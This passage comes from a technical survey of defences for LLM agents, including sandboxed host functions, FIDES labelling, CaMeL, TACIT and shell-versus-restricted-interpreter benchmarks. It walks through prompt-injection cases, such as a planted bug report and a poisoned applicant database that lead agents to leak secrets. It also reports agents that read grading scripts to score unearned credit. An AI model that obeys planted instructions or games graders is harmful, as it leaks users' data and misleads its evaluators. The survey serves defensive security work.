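| `send_email(to, text)` | a message to anyone | `email_manager(text)` |

Restrictions on the sandbox don't carry over to host functions. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can run generated code in a small virtual machine and limit it to certain web domains. Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) explains that the limit doesn't apply to the developer's own tools, which run in the application's process. A program confined to one domain can therefore reach any other if the developer gives it a general `fetch` tool.

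### Argument checks, credentials and approval

The host fills in the address for `email_manager(text)`, so a planted instruction can at worst send the manager the wrong text. If users need to write to other people, the function can take an address and check it against a list. `get_forecast` can check that its argument is a city name and build the URL itself.

The host should also keep the credentials. Microsoft offers Monty as another way to run generated code in its agent framework, and the package description, *agent-framework-monty* (2026), tells developers to put credentials, permission checks and lists of allowed destinations inside the host functions. Error messages can also leak credentials, so by default the package replaces the details of a failed host call with a generic message. The generic message makes it harder for the model to correct its program, but a host function can return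 a safe explanation as an ordinary value instead.

Keeping a token on the host prevents a program from stealing it, but the program can still use the token through any function it is allowed to call, such as the calendar assistant's `delete_event`.

Argument checks also examine only one call at a time. A list of allowed recipients might include every colleague, but checking a recipient against it doesn't show whether the message contains a lunch invitation or the user's payslip.

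A person reading the message could tell, so many agents ask for approval before an important action. Approval fits awkwardly with code actions. In Microsoft's framework, the user approves a whole program rather than each call inside it. If any tool available to the program needs approval, the user has to approve every program, even those that never use that tool. The feature's documentation, *CodeAct*, recommends keeping operations that need individual approval as ordinary tool calls. For Project X, the program would gather the emails, and the model would then request a single `send_email` call that the user can read first.

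That works well for one message, but fifty invitations would require fifty approval requests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* of confirmation fatigue, in which people start approving actions without considering them. The restriction comes from Microsoft's framework rather than the interpreter. Monty pauses at every host call, so a developer could build approval for individual calls inside a program.

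### FIDES, and the calls it doesn't see

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. Microsoft added an experimental version to its framework in May 2026. One label records integrity, as trusted or untrusted. The other records confidentiality, as public, private or "user identity", which covers things like personal details and passwords. When data from several sources combines, the result gets the strictest label of each kind.

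Confidentiality labels can also list who may read something. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. The attacker plants a report with instructions to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a public comment. If the model obeys and reads the file, the whole conversation counts as private, because FIDES has labelled the file private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the call or asks the user, even though the attacker has completely fooled the model.

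The drawback is that one untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES can avoid this by storing the email in a variable that the main model can refer to but not read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and answers the main model's questions about it. The main model can also restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries only one bit of information, so the developer's policy may accept it even from an untrusted email.

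In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every planted instruction. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. When Costa and colleagues switched the policy checks off, attacks succeeded again, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself.

Developers also have to label their data correctly. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted but public. Forgetting the integrity label is therefore fairly safe, but private email from an inbox tool without a confidentiality label can reach a tool that accepts public data.

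FIDES fails more completely when combined with Monty. FIDES runs its checks in middleware, a layer of software that handles each tool call the model makes. With Monty, the model makes one call to run a program, and the program then calls the host functions without going through that layer. Microsoft warns in the package it released on 12 November 2026 that FIDES's rules and labels therefore don't apply to those calls or to the values inside the program.

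In the bug-report example, a program that had both tools could read the file and post its contents even with FIDES switched on. If a developer gives Monty a tool with FIDES settings, the package logs a warning but runs the code anyway. The lack of a warning doesn't mean a tool is safe to use in Monty, because FIDES also applies default rules to tools that have no settings. Microsoft advises developers to keep any tool that needs FIDES out of Monty and have the model call it directly.

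Neither product is broken, but a developer might reasonably add Monty to save tokens and assume that FIDES still protects the agent. Checking the labels at each host call wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an email may pass through ten variables, a loop and a text template before it reaches `send_email`, and only the interpreter can track it through those steps.

### CaMeL: a plan the attacker can't rewrite

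CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind design, tracks labels inside its own interpreter for a restricted form of Python. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan but never reads what the tools return, while a quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023.

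Suppose the user gives the manager's address in the request. The privileged model might write this:

```python
emails = read_inbox()
summary = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Summarize progress on Project X: {emails}", str
)
send_email("manager@example.com", summary)
```

The interpreter calls `read_inbox` and stores the result with two labels, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it. It then passes the emails to the quarantined model, which returns a text summary. The summary inherits the emails' labels.

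Before calling `send_email`, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the arguments and their labels. The address came from the user, so it counts as trusted.

The stranger's email can't add a second `send_email` call, because the model that chooses the calls never reads it, but it can still change the data the calls use. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in a chat channel and then sends Bob a message. An attacker could post a false address in the channel, and the same plan would then send the message to the attacker.

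The label on the address prevents this if the policy requires a trusted recipient. But the policy also blocks the message when the address really is Bob's, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

Confidentiality rules can block legitimate work too. If a policy lets data go only to people who could already read it, the manager can't receive the Project X summary unless the original emails also went to the manager. Kolluri and colleagues' system instead allows a tool to send data if trusted information led to the call or if the recipients may already read the data. This lets the summary through because the user asked for it.

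### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL results in which one attack in 963 succeeded with o4-mini and none did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The effect on task completion is less clear. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL keeps "comparable task performance", whereas Kolluri and colleagues, citing the CaMeL and FIDES papers, report that such defenses reduce completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Both may be fair descriptions, since the reduction depends on the model, the type of task and the policies.

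Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. It completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's policies blocked most or all of the other 26. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but CaMeL would still treat an address from a chat channel as untrusted. They didn't run the tasks without CaMeL for comparison, so 26 isn't an exact count of the tasks lost to the policies.

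Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents is unfair, because the defended agent gets credit only for tasks it completes without help, while the undefended agent can take actions that a real product would ask someone to approve. When they allowed no approvals for either agent, a basic agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. With approvals allowed, the two completed about the same number of tasks, but the basic agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

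This is a good argument for agents that would otherwise ask before every important action. It is weaker for agents whose owners would let them run unattended, because the alternative is then to complete more tasks and accept the risk. The comparison also assumes that people correctly judge which calls to approve.

The paper's own system, Prudentia, tells the model the policies in advance so that it can plan around them, which raised the share of tasks completed without user approvals to 59.1%. Users can also endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten chores, the user can mark the email as trusted instead of approving ten actions. But a user who endorses the email without reading all of it may also approve an instruction an attacker hid in it.

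### Agents as tools, and rules about order

A host function can itself be an agent, and CaMeL's protection may then fail. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents using GPT-5.2. Each agent had CaMeL's separation of the two models but no policies on individual tools. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send it.

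The third agent treated that whole sentence as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as trusted text. The model then added a call that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the data lost its label when one agent passed it to another as an instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data separately and keeping the labels on the data. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new method. The applicant attack is a better reason to adopt the fix than the small difference between the last two figures, because an attacker who knew how the system worked would target the boundary between agents.

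CaMeL's policies also can't easily express rules about a whole plan, because each policy examines one call. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before anything runs. For example, a company could require its security agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer, or to close every incident ticket it opens. If the plan breaks a rule, the model receives an example of the violation and can repair the plan. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as rules about the plan. Others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

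### Capabilities in the type system

Odersky and colleagues put the protection into a programming language's types, which describe what kind of value each expression produces. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write Scala 3 and uses the language's experimental capture checking. A capability is a value that lets code do something, such as an object for writing to a file. A function's type lists the capabilities it can use. If the list is empty, the function is pure, so it can calculate a result but can't write a file or send a message.

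TACIT wraps private data in a type called `Classified`. A program can transform the contents only with a pure function. The email assistant's code might look like this:

```scala
val mail = readInbox()              // Classified[String]
mail.map(m => m.length)             // accepted
mail.map(m => sendEmail(other, m))  // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the last line before the program runs, because the function inside `map` uses the power to send email. If the agent prints the contents, the user sees the text but the agent's model receives only asterisks. A separate, trusted model can summarize the emails, and its summary is `Classified` too.

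The assistant still has to send that summary to the manager. The developer would need to supply a function that accepts `Classified` text and sends it only to approved people. The type system can ensure private data leaves only through such a function, but the developer still chooses who receives it.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project that contained secrets, using planted instructions and direct user requests for the secrets. In 131 trials for each model, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 11 direct requests and MiniMax M2.5 in 8. The design should produce a perfect score if the compiler and library work, because the types forbid exactly the leak that the test measures.

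On AgentDojo, TACIT stopped as many attacks as CaMeL. It completed these shares of the tasks:

| Tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call these results comparable, which is generous to TACIT because CaMeL did much better on the workspace and Slack tasks with o4-mini. CaMeL's 1.4% on travel looks like a fault in that run, since it scored 74.3% with the other model.

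Models had little trouble with the language itself, although capture checking is rare in their training data. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls, and at most 8% of their programs needed a second attempt. Most of the language was ordinary Scala, so this was an easier test than writing in Gleam or MoonBit.

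The same Scala feature can limit smaller pieces of code. In *LACUNA* (2026), an agent fills gaps in a program, and the code in a gap can't use a capability that isn't available at that point. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends capture checking and proves type safety for the extended system in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof is much stronger evidence than a bounty, but it covers a mathematical model, not all the compiler's code. Odersky and colleagues also say a further proof is needed for the restricted form of Scala that agents must write, which forbids reflection and unchecked type conversions.

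### Harm that passes every check

CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted. If an employee asks the assistant to email a client list to a competitor, the address comes from the user and the plan does what the user wanted. An innocent user can cause the same problem by pasting a web page into the request, since any instruction hidden in the page then counts as the user's own. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude attacks hidden in tool descriptions. TACIT is stricter in treating its cloud model as a possible attacker, but it doesn't stop users from misusing powers they legitimately have.

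A policy can also be wrong. The calendar assistant's developer might label all appointments as trusted because they come from the user's own calendar, even though other people write the invitations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that an event's description may be trustworthy only if the user wrote it. A stranger's invitation could then supply the recipient of an email and pass the check.

Even a correct policy has to let some untrusted text through, or the manager would never get a summary. The stranger's email might cause the quarantined model to report that Project X is on schedule when it is months late, and CaMeL would deliver the false report to the right person. The same happens if the model misinterprets the emails.

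Private information can also leak without any text being copied. For example, a program might post "back at three" in a public channel only when the calendar shows a medical appointment. The message contains nothing from the calendar, but anyone who knows the rule learns about the appointment. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these leaks because doing so would essentially forbid public actions after an agent had read anything private. TACIT doesn't cover leaks through timing, such as a program that runs longer when a secret has a certain value.

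All three designs rely on the host functions doing what their developers intended. If `email_manager` has a bug that lets the message text add another recipient, the interpreter will check the labels, approve the call and send the summary to both people. Host functions therefore need the same hostile testing that Pydantic paid for on Monty. Most of these functions exist in only one product, so each application's developer has to arrange that testing.

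## How much usefulness survives when the language is narrowed

A restricted interpreter with narrow host functions limits the damage an agent can do, but it also reduces the work the agent can finish. Few researchers have measured this reduction directly by giving the same model the same tasks with and without full execution. Two teams published such comparisons in autumn 2026. In office work, agents that could write only restricted Python programs earned between two thirds and five sixths of their score with a shell. On a set of harder terminal tasks, removing the shell cut the share of tasks solved by about a third.

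How much usefulness an agent loses depends heavily on the kind of work it does. An agent that combines calls to a few services may lose almost none, while one that has to compile and test software can lose most of it.

### Restricted Python against a shell

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways for an agent to act, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In one, the agent had only a shell. In another, it wrote Python programs for a restricted runtime and could act only by calling functions from a fixed catalog.

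The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a chat service, file storage, GitLab, a project tracker and 17 simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, mostly through shared documents and spreadsheets. The scores give credit for partly finished tasks:

| Benchmark and model | Score, shell | Score, restricted Python | Fully solved, shell | Fully solved, restricted Python |
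|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 29.9% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 45.1% | 47.7% | 24.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 40.1% | 30.0% | 22.3% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 37.8% | 28.3% | 20.6% |

The shell led by an average of 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 on APEX-Agents, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance. It was also cheaper in three of the four rows.

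However, the two agents differed in what they could reach as well as in their language. TheAgentCompany has no tool catalog, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 functions, covering only the operations they thought relevant. The shell agent could send any request to any service and run any program on the machine. On TheAgentCompany, agents that used the same catalog through ordinary tool calls scored 3.5 points lower than agents that wrote restricted programs. On APEX-Agents, the two scored about the same. Giving the tool-calling agents a shell as well raised their scores by 24.1 points on TheAgentCompany and 5.9 on APEX-Agents. The operations missing from the catalog may therefore have lowered the restricted agents' scores more than the limits on their Python did. The experiment can't settle this, because no agent had ordinary Python with only the catalog.

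Some of the loss may come from the test software. Agents writing restricted programs were more likely than any others to fail because their final message broke off, a problem that has little to do with the language.

The shell also made cheating easier. During development, agents with a shell took answers from the grading scripts in TheAgentCompany's public repository, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. Without those blocks, the shell's lead would probably have been larger, partly because agents would have received credit for work they hadn't done.

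### Combining API calls

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) separates how much an agent's tools can do from whether the agent has access to a computer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that had a narrow tool for each operation completed 32.9% of tasks on business platforms, and an agent with a terminal completed 72.7%. A third agent had no shell and no files, but its single tool could send any authenticated web request. It completed 73.5% and cost the least, at $0.15 per task.

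On these tasks, the terminal's advantage over narrow tools apparently came from access to each service's whole interface. According to the paper, its tasks probably understate the value of files and scripts. For example, an agent without loops needs another model call for every record in a bulk update. A restricted interpreter has loops, so one with a general request function should do very well at this kind of work.

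Like other broad host functions, though, a general request function gives the agent back much of the authority that the restricted language took away. A developer could compromise by letting the function read anything from one service but write only through a short list of operations, with no delete operation. A planted instruction might then make the agent read the wrong records, but couldn't make it delete them.

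Restricted code works well when the available functions already cover the job. In *I-PTC* (2026), GPT models wrote JavaScript that ran in a fresh sandbox and could call only the benchmark's functions, and they outperformed the same models making ordinary tool calls. Samuel Colvin, the founder of Pydantic, has said that answering one question about recent code changes on GitHub cost about $2 with tool calls and 4 cents when the model wrote code, partly because GitHub's replies are very long. Neither comparison included a shell, so they don't show what one would have added.

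### Querying and reshaping data

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (December 2025) describes replacing narrow tools with a shell. The agent answered employees' questions by writing SQL database queries, and it had 17 tools for jobs such as looking up table structures and checking syntax. Vercel replaced nearly all of them with one tool that ran shell commands in an isolated sandbox. The agent then succeeded on all five test questions, up from four, and its average time fell from 275 seconds to 77.

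Five questions are far too few to show a difference in accuracy. The speed gain is more convincing, although one question that took the old agent 724 seconds inflates it. Without that question, the old agent averages about 163 seconds and the new one about 62.

Vercel's sample code gives the agent two tools, a shell and a function that runs SQL, although Vercel says it cut the agent down to one. The agent used the shell to search files describing the company's data, then queried the database through the function, as before. The shell was needed for little more than reading and searching one folder, so a restricted interpreter with that folder mounted might have done nearly as well.

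Goyal (*Testing if "bash is all you need"*, 2026) got almost the opposite result with questions about GitHub issues. In the first run, an agent writing SQL answered every question correctly. An agent using shell commands on the same data, stored as files, got 52.7% right and cost more than six times as much. Even an agent that could only search and read files did better than the shell agent, at 63.0%.

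The shell in this test was just-bash, Vercel's TypeScript imitation of a shell, so it was a restricted interpreter too. It was very slow with 68,000 files. After Vercel fixed that and the testers corrected five wrong or ambiguous answers, the gap narrowed considerably. The most reliable agent had both SQL and the shell. It checked its query results by searching the files, so it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only SQL.

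SQL is already a language for one kind of task, and a model can be more accurate with an even narrower one. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested a system in which the model only chooses from named measures and categories, and ordinary software writes the SQL. They work for dbt Labs, which makes the system. They ran 11 questions about insurance data 20 times each.

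The narrow language could express eight of the 11 questions. On those, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were right every time, compared with 62.5% and 51.2% when they wrote SQL themselves. On the other three questions, both models scored zero with the narrow language, but 70% and 100% with their own SQL. Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model add three combined tables to the data, which let the narrow language express all 11 questions. With these tables, the models scored 98.2% and 100% using the narrow language, compared with 90.0% and 84.1% using their own SQL.

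A narrow language also fails more safely. If it can't express a question, the user gets an error, whereas a mistaken SQL query often returns a plausible but wrong number. That could justify using the narrower language for company accounts, even if it answers fewer questions.

### Numerical analysis with libraries

None of these experiments isolates the value of libraries such as Pandas. APEX-Agents comes closest, because its shell agents often wrote longer Python programs to analyze files. When Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to save scripts for later tasks, the agents wrote tools for financial modeling and for extracting text from documents. The catalog had no direct equivalent of these tools.

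But libraries can explain only part of the shell's 7.7-point lead on that benchmark. With every interface, agents failed mainly because they left out requirements, misapplied professional rules, or got figures or formatting wrong. Corporate law, which involves little calculation, showed the smallest differences between interfaces. An agent that mainly fits statistical models would presumably lose much more from a narrower interface.

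Small calculations fit a restricted language well. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a system for finding biological hypotheses in DNA and RNA sequences, in which a model writes short functions that measure features of each sequence. The functions may import only a few modules. The system discards and counts any that fail its checks, so researchers notice if a prompt starts producing unusable code. Discarding functions is acceptable because the system needs many candidates but no particular one.

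Monty has modules for basic mathematics, statistics and exact decimal arithmetic. Colvin doesn't expect it ever to run third-party packages such as Pandas, because it would have to reproduce the whole interface that connects compiled libraries to CPython. Pydantic instead plans shims, thin wrappers that pass a library's operations to the host.

Writing these wrappers can be awkward. For its price-collecting agent, Pydantic also had to wrap Playwright, a library that controls a web browser. A browser page can't move into Monty, so the host kept the open pages in a table and gave the program an object with each page's number. Pydantic called this approach "uglier than it should be" and has since built a general way to share host objects.

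A wrapper for DuckDB, a database that runs inside an application, would be simpler. One function that accepts SQL could do much of the table work that analysts do in Pandas, and Colvin says models write SQL very well when they know how the data is organized. The developer would have to turn off DuckDB's own ability to read files.

### Software engineering

In Mak and colleagues' study, the gap between a shell and ordinary tools was largest for software engineering. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent loses its shell on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0.0. Each task gives the agent a container and an instruction, then runs tests on what the agent leaves in the container.

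L3M is an agent system from Amazon. In its version without a shell, Claude Opus 5 had only tools whose effects the system could undo or had limited in advance, such as file edits and local commits. It could also write new tools in Lean, and a type checker limited these tools to the permissions the agent already had.

The agent solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once in three attempts with a shell, and 27.0% without one. Eisenach and colleagues describe this as two thirds of the performance with a shell, but the number of successful attempts fell by almost half, from 34 to 18. An agent without a shell can apparently still solve many of the tasks, but less reliably. The tools the agent wrote for itself added only one solved task.

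Claude Code, with all its permission checks off, solved 59.5% of the 37 tasks. With so few tasks, the size of the gap between it and L3M is very uncertain. L3M is also evidently a rough first version, and better tools might improve its results without giving it a shell.

Eisenach and colleagues also tried keeping the shell and having a second model review each command. Success rates hardly changed. Review increased model calls by about 85% and added a median of 8.6 seconds per reviewed command. Only 2.4% of those commands would have needed a person's decision. This approach is attractive for coding agents, but the experiment didn't measure how many attacks it would stop.

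Some well-known results suggest that a coding agent with a shell needs few other tools, but they don't show how well an agent would do without a shell. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) found that pass rates barely changed when coding agents could act only by executing code. These agents had fewer tools but were just as powerful, because they could still run any Python or shell command. Yang and colleagues also cite mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. It solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

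A host function for running tests would restore much of the lost usefulness, but also most of the power. A test suite runs the project's code, so an agent that can edit the project and start its tests can run anything. Compilers and build tools can also execute code from the project. Eisenach and colleagues therefore suggest assigning building and running to separate agents, so that the one that writes a program can't start it. The build still needs an operating-system sandbox.

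### How Monty's subset grew

Monty's history gives some idea of which parts of Python agents miss. The table combines Pydantic's February article with two later pages, Pydantic's *The Python Subset* and Pydantic's *Limitations*:

| | February 2026 | Intermediate version | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard modules | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| Classes | none | simple, without inheritance | may inherit from the program's own classes |
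| `with` statements | no | yes | yes |
| `match` statements | no | no | yes |
| Outside packages | no | no | no |

Most of the modules are incomplete. Early additions included `json`, `re` and `datetime`, which handle structured data, text patterns and dates. This fits the idea that agents' programs mostly move and reshape data.

Colvin said in February that he was amazed by how rarely models needed classes. He had decided against building on Starlark because he wanted to choose the language's features based on the code models tend to write. His principle was to "give the LLM what it wants", and Pydantic asked users to report Python features that models tried to use.

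By that principle, support for classes implies that models did try to use them, but the list of features is weak evidence of demand because Pydantic doesn't say how often models tried each one. AI has also made features easier to add. Colvin says models are unusually good at building interpreters, since they have learned how Python should behave and can compare the results with CPython's.

Despite pressure to widen the language, its main limits remain. Pydantic still leaves out modules for networking and for starting other programs. It has added `eval`, `exec` and string formatting with `format`. These are much less dangerous in Monty than in restricted CPython, but each adds Rust code that could contain a memory error.

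### Do models simply rewrite rejected code?

Willison (2026) argued in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* that Monty's lack of classes at the time wasn't really a problem, because a model would read the error and try something else.

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that the model needs exactly *k* attempts is *q*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *q*), and the expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − *q*). If one program in five fails, the model needs 1.25 attempts on average, or one extra attempt for every four tasks. The first three attempts would all fail on less than 1% of tasks.

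Published failure rates give these estimates:

| Programs | Share that failed | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python in DrugClaw | under 1% | about 1.01 |
| Restricted Python, APEX-Agents | 13.8% | 1.16 |
| Shell, APEX-Agents | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Restricted Python, TheAgentCompany | 34.8% | 1.53 |
| Shell, TheAgentCompany | 7.9% | 1.09 |

The first rate, from *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, counts only programs that broke the language's rules. When that happens, DrugClaw sends the original question straight to the data source instead of asking for a rewrite, which is sensible when a simpler method can still give an answer. The other four rates include every kind of failure, such as tool errors, so the language probably caused only some of them.

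By this formula, rewriting adds little work, but the formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. In He and colleagues' tests of Soteria, the verified plan language, 23% of plans passed at the first attempt. If retries were independent, about 90% should have passed within eight retries, but only 38 of 60 did. Some tasks were much harder than others, and retrying those helped less than the formula predicts.

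A missing library is the extreme case. A model can replace a simple Pandas calculation with a loop, but it can't rewrite a program that reads scanned pages if nothing in the interpreter recognizes text in images. Suppose 5% of tasks have no possible rewrite, each attempt at the others fails with probability 0.2, and the host allows five attempts. The impossible tasks raise the average number of attempts only from 1.25 to about 1.44, so a developer watching that average might miss that one task in twenty always fails.

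An agent also needs a clear error to rewrite a program. Pydantic's *Python language / parser* lists features that Monty rejects before a program starts, including `del` statements and functions that use `yield`. The error message names the unsupported feature. Other gaps appear only while the program runs. According to Pydantic's *Classes*, a program that calls `super()`, the usual way to use a parent class's method, stops with an undefined-name error. By then it may already have sent an invitation, and a rewritten program could send it again.

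Some differences between Monty and Python produce no error. In Python, a class can define when its objects count as false in an `if` statement, but Monty ignores that definition and treats them all as true. Monty can also give a different answer when a program checks whether a list contains NaN, a value that often marks missing data. These cases should be rare in short scripts, but they are harder to notice than a missing feature, and a model has no reason to rewrite a program that seems to have worked.

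### Does an agent need a whole computer?

In Pydantic's *Your agents need a sandbox, not a desert*, Colvin argues that many agents need only enough computing to write code, call tools and keep intermediate data away from the model. A full machine solves a much bigger problem and adds complexity and delay for the developer. Colvin has also pointed out that a person usually watches a coding agent, whereas nobody watches each command an agent runs inside a cloud application. He says the usual advice to use a full Linux machine suits the companies that sell sandboxes, though Pydantic sells an alternative.

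*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite approach. Every task gets the same Linux container with a shell, a file editor, Python and a few scientific libraries, and the model installs whatever else it needs. The best argument for a full machine is that the developer doesn't have to predict which tools a task will require. Mak and colleagues' results support this argument, since even with their catalog of 60 functions, agents did much worse than they did with a shell.

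The start-up delay that Colvin mentions is trivial for tasks like Mak and colleagues', which took their shell agents two to four minutes each. A more serious drawback is that isolating the machine doesn't limit what the agent can do with a login it needs, such as one for a company's GitLab. A fixed catalog can leave out dangerous operations, but someone has to choose to exclude them, and Mak and colleagues' catalog included functions for deleting projects and files.

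They recommend a shell where the developer can isolate it, and restricted programs where security or legal rules require a fixed list of actions. That seems right for the office work they tested, although better functions would probably make restricted programs more competitive. An agent that may have to repair any software project needs a computer, but there is little reason to give it one if the developer can list the operations it needs, as with the calendar assistant.

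A developer can also combine the two by running programs in a restricted interpreter first and starting a container only for tasks that need a compiler or a large library. But an attacker could plant text that makes the model request a library it doesn't need, so the container should hold no secrets and have no access to the user's accounts.
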